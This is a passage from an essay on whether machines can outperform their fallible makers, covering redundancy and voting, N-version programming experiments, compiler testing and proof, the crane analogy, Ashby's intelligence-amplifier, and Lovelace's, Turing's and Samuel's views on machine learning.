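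A real vote counter also fails sometimes. If its failure rate is *ε*, von Neumann's formula for the failure rate of the whole arrangement is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³). If the counter and the copies each fail 1 percent of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than using one copy and no vote. Von Neumann recognised that a machine cannot be more reliable than the part that produces its final answer.

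He got around this apparent limit on unreliable parts by designing a machine with no single last part. In his design, a bundle of many lines carries each message. The message is yes if at least 93 percent of the lines are on and no if at most 7 percent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Some parts calculate with whole bundles, and others restore bundles that have begun to drift towards the middle. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3 percent of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in fewer than one in a billion operations.

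Von Neumann estimated that engineers would have had to multiply the equipment in a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes about 14,000 times for it to run eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the day. The design also needs fairly reliable parts. If they fail more than about 1.07 percent of the time, enlarging the bundles cannot make malfunctions as rare as one likes.

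Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out a cheaper arrangement for computers that nobody could repair during use, such as those in spacecraft. They divided the computer into modules, tripled each module and put three vote counters between stages, so that the computer could still work if one counter failed. In one example, the original computer had a 37 percent chance of running for as long as required. Dividing it into 60 modules raised this to 95 percent if the counters were perfect. If each counter was 99.9 percent reliable, 67 modules achieved the same.

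Lyons and Vanderkulk also point out that voting reduces reliability when each copy is wrong more often than right. If each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 35 percent of the time. So the method doesn't show that every collection of fallible parts can become reliable by checking itself.

Voting also depends on errors being independent. Von Neumann's calculations require errors to be scattered randomly through a bundle of lines, so he proposed shuffling the lines between stages. He warned that without shuffling, a machine with feedback might keep repeating a mistake. He also acknowledged that it was unrealistic to assume a constant failure rate for each part, since parts change with time and conditions.

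Design errors are a harder case because three copies of the pocket calculator described earlier would all make the same rounding error, so the vote would be unanimous. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* distinguishes hardware from software on this point. Physical parts can wear out independently, but it doesn't follow that design mistakes in programs will also be independent.

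### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to have a separate team write each copy to the same specification. Engineers call this *N-version programming*, where *N* is the number of versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently.

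Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and the researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

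Of the 27 programs, 21 failed at least once, although all had passed the acceptance test. This supports the flaw premise as a claim about probability. But all 27 were right on more than 99 percent of the cases, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent. Most were also more reliable than their programmers had estimated. We can therefore infer little about how often a program fails from the fact that it has a flaw.

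The worst program failed 9,656 times in a million. A program that bad has about a 14 percent chance of passing all 200 random test cases, while one that fails once in 10,000 has about a 98 percent chance. Such a test may therefore catch bad programs fairly well but miss almost all of the good but imperfect ones.

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed at once. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

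Their account of the faults shows how programmers working separately made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with the other two points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with the other two on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

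Four others compared the cosines of angles where the specification asked them to compare the angles. This works in exact arithmetic for angles up to 180 degrees. But small angles have nearly equal cosines (the cosine of 0 degrees is 1 and that of 1 degree is about 0.99985), so a computer that rounds off the last digits can treat two different small angles as equal. This fault rarely made the four programs fail on the same case. People can therefore share a misunderstanding without their programs always failing on the same cases.

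About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students' having the same teachers doesn't explain them. The programmer with the most experience of comparable systems, who had worked at two major laboratories, also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which would make the tested programs' faults more alike than those of the first drafts.

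Voting among programs would have reduced failures in the experiment, though the experiment is sometimes taken to show that voting doesn't work. The published counts imply that if an engineer picked three of the 27 programs at random, two or more would fail together on about 37 cases in a million, on average. A single program failed on about 702 in a million on average, so voting would cut failures to about a nineteenth. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 1 case in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use voting but would have greatly overestimated its safety.

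Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other problems. Their paper caused a long dispute anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that supporters of the method had misdescribed what they did. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that programs fail independently where it matters most, in systems that lives depend on. The acceptable rate of failure in these systems is so low that nobody can run enough tests.

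Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program, because language models have made each version much cheaper to produce. If the same model writes all the versions, Reid's remark about the shop applies to them even more clearly than it did to the 27 students.

### Random programs and compilers

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can carry out. It counts as a machine for this argument, and a fault in it can put errors into correctly written programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for the programming language C with Csmith, a tool they wrote for the purpose.

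Csmith generates random but valid C programs, each of which has only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler was probably at fault, so no one had to know the correct result in advance.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues found and reported more than 325 faults that the compilers' developers hadn't known about. Every compiler they tested, including some routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One widely distributed version of the GCC compiler mistranslated a three-line function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the translated program returned true.

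This looks like very good evidence for the flaw premise, since skilled teams had built and tested all these compilers for years. But fallible people also built the tool that exposed the faults, and developers later fixed most of those reported in the two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM.

The vote among compilers also worked better than Knight and Leveson's experiment might suggest. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a program. They think this is because most of the faults were in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, where different compilers represent the program in very different ways. The two findings aren't quite comparable, since Knight and Leveson counted programs that failed on the same case, even if they gave different wrong answers. Still, the contrast suggests that independence varies from one kind of product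 to another, and that engineers have to measure it.

### Proof that a machine can check

Testing covers one case at a time. A routine that multiplies two whole numbers of up to eight digits has about 10¹⁶ possible inputs, so testing them all at a million per second would take over 300 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. People make mistakes in proofs too, but they can write a proof in such small steps that a fairly simple program can check each one.

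Whoever writes such a proof, whether a person or an AI system, may be careless or confused, but the checker, if it works properly, will reject any step that doesn't follow. People need to trust only the checker, which can be far smaller than the product, and the statement of what the proof has established.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in this way that large parts of it translate programs correctly. Yang and colleagues used about six years of computer time trying to break it, and found no mistranslations in the version under development in early 2011. They found faults in the rearranging stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. Testing can't establish that no fault remains, but the difference is striking given that comparably skilled and fallible people made all these compilers.

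They did find faults in earlier versions. Six were in the front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be yes, but CompCert's translation gave no, because it compared the two as numbers that can't be negative. After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to include this kind of conversion.

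Another problem showed the limit of proof more clearly. On PowerPC processors, CompCert sometimes generated an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has 16 bits for that number, so it can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The proof hadn't ruled this out because CompCert's formal description of the processor didn't include this restriction. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject any out-of-range number, and in this case it did.

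A proof shows only that a product meets its specification, and people write the specification. Suppose the specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

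Someone can correct that omission in a sentence, but often there is no precise specification to correct. Yang and colleagues say that automated verification could not catch many of the faults in ordinary compilers because nobody had written down exactly what the relevant parts were supposed to do.

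## Lifting machines as a counterexample and as an analogy

A machine can have flaws and still do things its makers can't. The usual example is a crane, which people cite against the ceiling premise, the claim that nothing can be better than its makers in any respect. Some AI researchers also compare AI to machines that exceed human strength. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI. Live Science's *It will be comparable with the industrial revolution* quotes his prediction that machine learning will exceed people in intellectual ability, as earlier machines exceeded them in physical strength. In a radio interview reported in Morning Star's *We must be very careful about speed of AI development*, he said that human strength stopped mattering much once machines could dig ditches.

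A crane can lift more than the engineers and workers who design and build it, which disproves the ceiling premise that a machine cannot be better than its makers. But it is much weaker evidence about intelligence.

### How a weak person lifts a heavy load

Suppose a load weighing 1,000 newtons, about the weight of a large man, hangs from a block of pulleys. Four strands of a single rope run between this block and another fixed overhead. Because the pulleys turn freely, the tension is the same all along the rope, so each strand carries a quarter of the weight. A person can therefore raise the load by pulling the free end with slightly more than 250 newtons. Engineers call the ratio of the load to the pull the *mechanical advantage*, which is 4 here.

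To raise the load by 1 metre, she has to shorten all four strands by a metre, so she pulls in 4 metres of rope. Work is force multiplied by distance, so she does 250 × 4 = 1,000 joules. Lifting the load directly would also take 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 joules, so the tackle increases her force but not her energy. UC Santa Barbara's *Pulleys, small* shows that the same holds for two strands or six, if we ignore friction and the weight of the lower block.

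Western Washington University's *Ropes and Pulleys* points out that one person could lift an elephant with enough strands. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 49,000 newtons, so someone pulling with 500 newtons would need about 100 strands and would have to haul in 100 metres of rope to raise it one metre.

An engine removes this trade-off by adding energy from fuel, so the operator only has to move a lever. A worker who can sustain about 75 watts (a tenth of a horsepower) needs 22 minutes to raise a tonne by 10 metres, however good the tackle. A crane with a 10-kilowatt engine does it in about ten seconds, ignoring losses.

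### What the crane refutes

Under the ceiling premise, no product can surpass its makers in any respect, so a single exception refutes it. A crane is an exception because it can lift heavier loads than the people who made it can. It doesn't need to resemble a computer or a mind to count, because the premise covers all products.

Twenty people could lift a tonne if each took 50 kilograms, so a small crane might lift more than any one of its makers but not more than all of them together. But the largest cranes lift well over 1,000 tonnes. At 50 kilograms each, that would take more than 20,000 people, far more than could reach the load.

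A crane's operator supplies almost none of the energy that lifts the load. An operator who pushes a lever with 10 newtons over 10 centimetres does 1 joule of work, while raising a tonne by 10 metres takes about 98,000. It would therefore be misleading to say that the crane lifts nothing and that people lift things with it. That description fits the hand tackle, where every joule comes from the person pulling the rope. People still deserve the credit for designing the crane, but that doesn't affect how well it performs, which is what the ceiling premise is about.

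Someone defending the argument can retreat to a narrower premise, that nothing can be better than its makers at anything intellectual. Cranes aren't counterexamples to that premise, but a pocket calculator is if multiplication is intellectual, and anyone who thinks it isn't would have to explain what counts as intellectual. The narrower premise is also harder to support. It can't rest on the idea that nobody can give what they don't have, because crane builders give their cranes a strength they lack themselves.

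### Ashby's intelligence-amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied how machines and brains regulate themselves, tried to base a design on the comparison. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems beyond any human intellect.

Ashby begins by observing that answers are easy to produce. A child doodling at random could write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. If we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a binary code, then by Ashby's calculation every cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than 100,000 times a second. It produces false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less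 productive but more selective. Ashby concludes that solving a problem is a matter of selection, and that a machine could do it by generating possibilities at random and picking out the right ones.

Ashby then considers a critic who says that such a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He finds this plausible enough to examine carefully. He says medieval engineers, who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys, must often have made a similar argument. They would have reasoned that no machine worked by a man can put out more work than he puts in, so no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet one man shovelling coal into a furnace can keep all the wheels of a factory turning.

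The stoker manages this without breaking the law of conservation of energy because he supplies only the energy to lift the coal into the furnace. The burning coal supplies the energy to make steam and turn the wheels. Raising a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, while burning it releases about 25 million. The medieval engineers were right that no machine puts out more energy than goes into it, but they wrongly assumed that all of that energy had to come from the man.

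Ashby applies the same method to selection. In *selection amplification*, the designer makes a small selection, which starts something that makes a much larger one. A gardener who wants the stones out of his soil can choose a sieve, which then separates them. The directors of a large firm can appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the rest of the staff.

Ashby measures the effect by counting selections in bits. A choice between two options is one bit, and every doubling of the options adds another, so a choice among *N* options is log₂ *N* bits. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then also selects Green, by finding his number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

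This amplification is real but unimpressive. Ashby could have looked up the number himself, and the secretary could find it only because the telephone company had collected the numbers and put the names in order. The sieve performs thousands of separate selections after the gardener has made one decision, but nobody would call it intelligent. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the introduction to a later reprint of the paper, states the condition Ashby needs, which is that a selection-amplifier amplifies intelligence to the extent that intelligence is essentially selection.

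Ashby had already built a machine that selected settings he hadn't chosen. His *homeostat* had four boxes of electrical components that affected one another, and it came to rest only when four needles were stable at their central positions. A bystander could change the settings inside the boxes at random. If this unsettled the needles, the machine tried one new combination after another until the needles were stable again. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which would keep the needles stable.

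Ashby answers the objection that all 300,000 settings still came from the designer by noting that the designer could instead connect the machine to a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube, which would never run out of new settings. He also proves that if such a machine settles, it settles in a state that meets the designer's condition, though the proof does not show that it will ever settle.

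The critic is still right about some machines. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a programmer who lists every good chess move in advance, and whose program can therefore be no better than she is. A program that works out more alternatives than she could, and remembers which ones succeeded, can exceed her. (Ashby had discussed mechanical chess players in a journal article of 1952.)

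Ashby had doubts about the word "amplifier". According to *Amplifier*, an index of his journal in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, he wrote in 1952 that he wanted a selection "supplementer", not a multiplier. In 1953 he wrote that the homeostat does not amplify, and in 1954 that it does. "Supplementer" seems the better word for his own examples. The coal adds its own energy to the stoker's rather than multiplying it, and the directory adds the telephone company's information to Ashby's choice of plumber.

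### How long the search takes

Ashby expected critics to say that his method would take too long ever to be useful, and he spent the second half of the paper answering them.

His chess example overstates the problem. With ten men on each side and six possible moves for each man, he counts 6¹⁰ possibilities at every turn, and 6⁴⁰ for two moves by each player. A machine that examined a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But this assumes that all ten men move at once. Chess players move one man at a time, so there are about 60 possibilities at each turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, over the four turns. The same machine could examine these in 13 seconds.

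Another of his examples does show the difficulty. Suppose a problem's answer consists of a thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and examining one per second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine that examined a trillion per second would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years.

Opening a safe with six ten-digit dials is a small version of the same problem. The safe has a million possible codes, so a burglar trying one a second may need 11.6 days. Each additional dial would multiply that time by ten, so a seventh would make it 116 days.

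Ashby answers that few real problems are as bad as this, because the searcher can often use a model that is quicker to search than the real thing. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams calculated Neptune's position in a few months, whereas searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.

Earlier knowledge also narrows the search. If the burglar knows the first three digits, only 1,000 codes remain, and he needs at most 17 minutes. Searching is also easier when small changes usually have small effects. An aircraft designer who changes a wing slightly can often see whether the design has improved and continue in that direction, whereas a burglar gets no sign that his code is only one digit off.

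The search shortens most when the searcher can find each part of the answer separately. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the burglar needs at most 60 trials, which take a minute. In Ashby's example of a thousand settings, the number of trials falls from 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to 100,000, and the search takes a little over a day. The theoretical minimum, reached by asking yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities, is 20 questions for the safe and about 6,650 for the thousand settings.

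Whether any of this helps depends on the problem. If the right answers are scattered without any pattern, no method does better than random search, and the no-free-lunch theorems later made a related point precise. Ashby hoped to use his machine on economies. He had some reason to think that economies divide into partly independent parts, but he admitted that nobody had studied this adequately and claimed only that his method might work.

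### How to judge an argument from analogy

Ashby has a separate argument, based on his theory of selection, but most people who mention cranes have no such theory and are arguing by analogy. In such an argument, we know that a *source* has some feature and infer that a similar *target* has it too. Here the source is lifting, the target is thinking, and the feature is that machines can far exceed their makers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), arguments by analogy sometimes support a firm prediction and sometimes show only that an idea is worth investigating.

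The number of likenesses is a poor measure of an analogy's strength. Thomas Reid, whose reply to the sceptic appeared earlier, noted that the other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have living creatures too, but his list leaves out most of what living things need. Some likenesses are irrelevant. For example, "is the same colour as" and "is the same length as" follow the same logical rules. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. But it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

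The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good scientific analogy must meet three conditions. The source and target must share some observable features, those features must be causally connected in the source to the feature being inferred, and the two must not be known to differ in any essential way. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. The analogy stopped meeting Hesse's third condition when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

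The Stanford Encyclopedia considers these conditions too strict, partly because they would rule out analogies in mathematics, which don't involve causation. It describes a more flexible account by the philosopher Paul Bartha. His account requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. We should judge this suggestion by whether the proof for rectangles relies on anything that is missing in three dimensions, not by how much boxes look like rectangles.

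The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks that whether an analogy is good depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists. On either view, we need to know why cranes can lift more than their builders before we can tell whether the same explanation applies to thinking.

### Where thinking differs from lifting

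A crane can lift more than its builders because steel bears loads that muscles can't and fuel supplies the energy. The builders also have to arrange these properly, which they can do without being strong because they understand forces and can see whether the load goes up. The analogy therefore supports a conclusion about thinking only if people who are poor at some mental task can get the ability they lack from something else, and can tell whether it has worked.

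Lifting also has a single scale. A crane that can raise a tonne of bricks can raise a tonne of timber, and two such cranes can raise two tonnes between them. Mental abilities don't combine or transfer so neatly. Ten average chess players don't add up to a champion, and someone who multiplies quickly may be a poor judge of whether a witness is lying. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), Hinton says that large AI systems know thousands of times as much as any one person but are only about as creative as the average person, and much less creative than Newton or Shakespeare. If he is right, whether they have exceeded people depends on which ability is being compared.

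It is usually obvious whether a crane has lifted its load. Some mental tasks are nearly as easy to check, such as factorising a large number, because anyone with a calculator can multiply the factors together. Others are very hard to check. In Ashby's example of a social problem, the goal is a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A government could meet the first condition by conscripting the unemployed, and could appear to meet the second by telling the police to stop recording crimes. A machine that searched for any way of meeting the conditions might find these methods before a better one. This problem did not arise with the homeostat, because Ashby only wanted its needles to be stable.

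Trials can also be slow and expensive. A homeostat can try another setting almost at once, while a government may wait years to see what a new tax does. This is a good reason to search in a model, as Ashby recommends, but the results then depend on how accurate the model is.

These differences weaken the analogy more for some tasks than for others. The analogy works fairly well for factorising numbers, where success has a clear measure and answers are easy to check, but badly for governing a country.

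### What could play the part of fuel

TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared Ashby's proposed machine to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. An engine needs fuel, and it isn't obvious what corresponds to fuel in a machine that thinks.

In 1956, Ashby proposed driving a problem-solving machine by the natural tendency of systems to settle into equilibrium. An engineer who wants to raise ore up a mine shaft connects it to something that is going to change anyway, such as burning coal, so that the change also lifts the ore. Ashby's designer likewise builds the machine so that it comes to rest when, and only when, the problem is solved, and then leaves it to settle. This explains why the machine keeps searching, but not how it could find an answer sooner than chance would.

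Ashby gave a more useful answer in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), where he argued that neither brains nor machines can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. This resembles the law the stoker must obey. A machine's ability to select must come from somewhere, but not all of it has to come from the designer.

Computation, data and feedback are the obvious candidates for fuel in AI, and the safe shows how they differ. A computer that tries 1,000 codes a second needs at most 17 minutes to try all million, so more computation saves time. Data, such as the first three digits, saves exactly as much. If the safe gives no sign when the code is right, the computer lacks feedback. It can then enter every code without identifying the correct one, and more computation won't help.

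AI systems use all three. Training takes computation, the examples are data, and in reinforcement learning the score is feedback. Hinton writes that neural networks work better as engineers make them bigger and give them more data, and he expects heavy investment to keep improving them. This sounds like fitting a larger engine and burning more fuel, but it is a generalisation from experience, and we can't use it to predict how much better a system will become at any particular task.

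A litre of diesel releases about 36 million joules, so a crane that turns 30 percent of this into lifting can raise a tonne by about 1,100 metres in total. Two litres will do twice as much, whatever the load. But each extra dial on a safe multiplies the computation the burglar needs by ten, so doubling his computation isn't enough for even one more dial. Data is also less versatile than diesel, since a perfect record of the owner's favourite numbers might open the safe but would be useless for diagnosing an illness. And while the stoker did not make the coal, people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so much of a language model's fuel comes from its makers if those writers count among them.

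### An I.Q. of a million

The lifting analogy led Ashby to misuse I.Q. He estimated that a worker's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower and that machinery gives him a thousand, which is 10,000 times as much. He wrote that an intelligence-amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker "an I.Q. of a million". He had evidently multiplied the average I.Q., 100, by 10,000.

Horsepower can be multiplied like this because it has a true zero and equal units, so a 20-horsepower engine does twice as much work per hour as a 10-horsepower one. An I.Q. score only shows where a person stands among other people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and usually scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, just as a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C.

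A standard deviation on this scale is 15 points, so a score of a million would be more than 66,000 standard deviations above the average. No group of people is large enough to contain someone who ranks that high, so the score doesn't describe any performance. An older method divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. To score a million this way, a ten-year-old would need a mental age of 100,000.

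Ashby also took the absence of scores above 200 as evidence that human intellect is as limited as human muscle. He may have been right about the limit, but the scores don't show it. If they follow the bell curve that test makers aim for, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score above 200, so we should expect none. And if everyone became twice as good at every question, the test makers would eventually reset the average to 100.

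Ashby didn't need the I.Q. figure, because a machine that solves problems no person has been able to solve surpasses people at those problems.

### What the crane leaves unproved

A crane surpasses its makers in lifting strength, which everyone knows how to measure. This doesn't show that intelligence can be measured in the same way. We can measure skill at multiplication and chess, but "intelligence" may be only a convenient name for many separate abilities. If so, a machine can exceed its makers in every such ability we can measure, and there will be no further fact about whether it is more intelligent.

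The crane doesn't show that a machine that is better than people at one thing will be better in general. It can lift 1,000 tonnes but can't tie a shoelace. The industrial revolution produced machines that were better than people at digging, weaving, pumping and hauling, but mostly a different kind of machine for each job. If AI followed the same pattern, we would expect many specialised systems. A single system may still come to exceed people at everything, but cranes aren't evidence that it will.

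Cranes are not perfect either. They tip over, their cables snap, and operators overload them, so manufacturers state a maximum load and careful owners have the cables inspected. Their greater strength also makes a failure more serious, since a crane may drop 20 tonnes on a street rather than the 20 kilograms a person who slips may drop on someone's foot.

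## The claim that a program does only what it was told

A defender of the ceiling premise can accept that cranes are stronger than their builders and still think computers are different. Steel bears a load without instructions, but programmers have to tell a computer everything it does. A program may therefore seem unable to have more skill than its programmers put into it. The makers here are the people who write a particular program, and in the most important early example one man did most of the work.

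### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The best-known statement of this view comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To discourage exaggerated ideas about the engine, Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

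People often take Lovelace to mean that a machine can do *only* what we order. That is probably right, since she went on to deny that the Analytical Engine could anticipate any mathematical truth. But someone can know how to order a calculation without knowing how it will come out. Suppose a programmer tells a computer to divide 8,051 by 2, 3, 4 and so on until there is no remainder. The computer stops at 83. The programmer gave it every instruction but may not have known that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

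Lovelace understood that a machine can follow people's instructions to a result nobody has worked out. Her notes include a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. She told Babbage in a letter that she wanted to show the engine working something out before any person had. Her remark is therefore about the limits on what procedures people can give a machine, and much less about what those procedures can produce. It also leaves open whether people could write a procedure for learning.

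### Turing's teacher and pupil

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing considered a version of the objection which holds that any intelligence a machine shows only reflects its creator's. He replied that this is like crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but he wouldn't claim the discoveries unless he had passed them on to the pupil. He might have a broad idea of what the pupil would do, without foreseeing any of the details.

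If a violin pupil plays better than her teacher, the teacher is the worse violinist, and she would still be the worse violinist if she had somehow built the pupil's brain. This answers a possible objection to comparing programmers with teachers, which is that a programmer makes the whole program, including its ability to learn, while a teacher doesn't make the pupil's brain. That difference may well mean that the programmer deserves more credit than a teacher.

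Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answers Lovelace by name. He agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words don't rule out a machine that learns. She had seen no evidence that machines could learn, and had no reason to claim they could. Turing adds that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can think for itself, a large and fast enough version of the Engine could too.

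Turing then takes up two variants of the objection. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he responds by asking who can be certain that his own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or from following well-known general principles. To the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, he responds that machines surprise him often, mainly because he works out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be surprised by his own bad arithmetic even when the machine has done nothing impressive.

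His explanation of the objection is more useful. He thinks philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that knowing a fact means immediately knowing all its consequences. If that were true, someone who knew the rules of chess would already know the best move in every position, and a machine that worked it out would add nothing. But people don't know all the consequences of what they know, so working them out is valuable.

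Turing also distinguishes two kinds of machine error. In an *error of functioning*, an electrical or mechanical fault makes the machine depart from its design. In an *error of conclusion*, the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples will sometimes make errors of conclusion even if it follows its instructions exactly. So a machine that does only what it was told can still be wrong, and it need not repeat its programmer's false beliefs.

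### How a machine could learn

Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it with rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. He had tried this with a simple machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow. Turing notes that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well.

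Turing argues that a machine can follow fixed rules and still change some of its rules by learning, because the rules that change are less fundamental than the ones that don't. He compares this to the United States Constitution, under which Congress can pass and repeal laws for two centuries while the procedure for passing them stays much the same. In a learning program, the programmer writes a procedure, and that procedure changes the program's settings. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

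### The father of a chess champion

In 1952, W. Ross Ashby, whose intelligence-amplifier appeared in the previous section, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He was speaking at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York on control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted the machine to win by better judgement, not by calculating more moves ahead, so if the designer could see only three moves ahead, the machine should be limited to three as well.

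Ashby compared the designer to a father who plays chess badly but wants his son to be a champion. If the father corrects every move by his own ideas, he will probably produce another bad player. The son has a better chance if he tries things his father would never have thought of and learns from the results of his games. A machine could do the same by varying its play at random and keeping the variations that won.

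Two of the engineers present objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked on von Neumann's computer at Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that randomness adds no information. A random source contains no information about chess, so connecting one to a machine can't be the reason the machine plays well.

Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible settings and one of them is the best. A designer who can't tell good settings from bad has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it. Choosing with a noisy vacuum tube gives the same chance, so Bigelow and Wiesner were right about the tube. Now suppose the settings play one another in a knockout tournament and, for simplicity, that the better setting always wins. After 1,023 matches only the best one remains, so the designer can find it from the results even though he still can't tell good settings from bad himself.

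The machine gets its information from the results, each of which supplies at most one bit if there are no draws. Ashby was therefore right that the machine could outplay its designer, as long as the improvement comes from correction by results. His random source isn't essential, since the tournament would go just as well if the machine tried the settings in numerical order. Randomness is mainly useful for producing candidates that the designer would have left out because they looked foolish.

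Bigelow and Wiesner could have gone further and argued that if the machine learns only by playing against itself, every result follows from the rules of chess, the program and the random numbers, so in a sense the designer had already supplied everything. This is true, but it is the case Turing described, in which the designer supplies facts without knowing all their consequences. The tournament revealed some of those consequences.

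### The scoring formula in Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a learning program of this kind playing checkers by 1955. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains how the program chose its moves and how it learned.

The program looked several moves ahead and gave a score to each position it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions worth 9 and −4, and another between positions worth 3 and 1. The opponent would choose −4 after the first move and 1 after the second, so the program plays the second.

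The score was mostly a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

Each *x* measured one feature of the position, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other, and each *w* was the weight of that feature. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. Samuel didn't tell the program which features mattered most, or even whether each one was good or bad.

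Samuel did fix the piece advantage, which counted a king as worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He regarded this as part of the definition of the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

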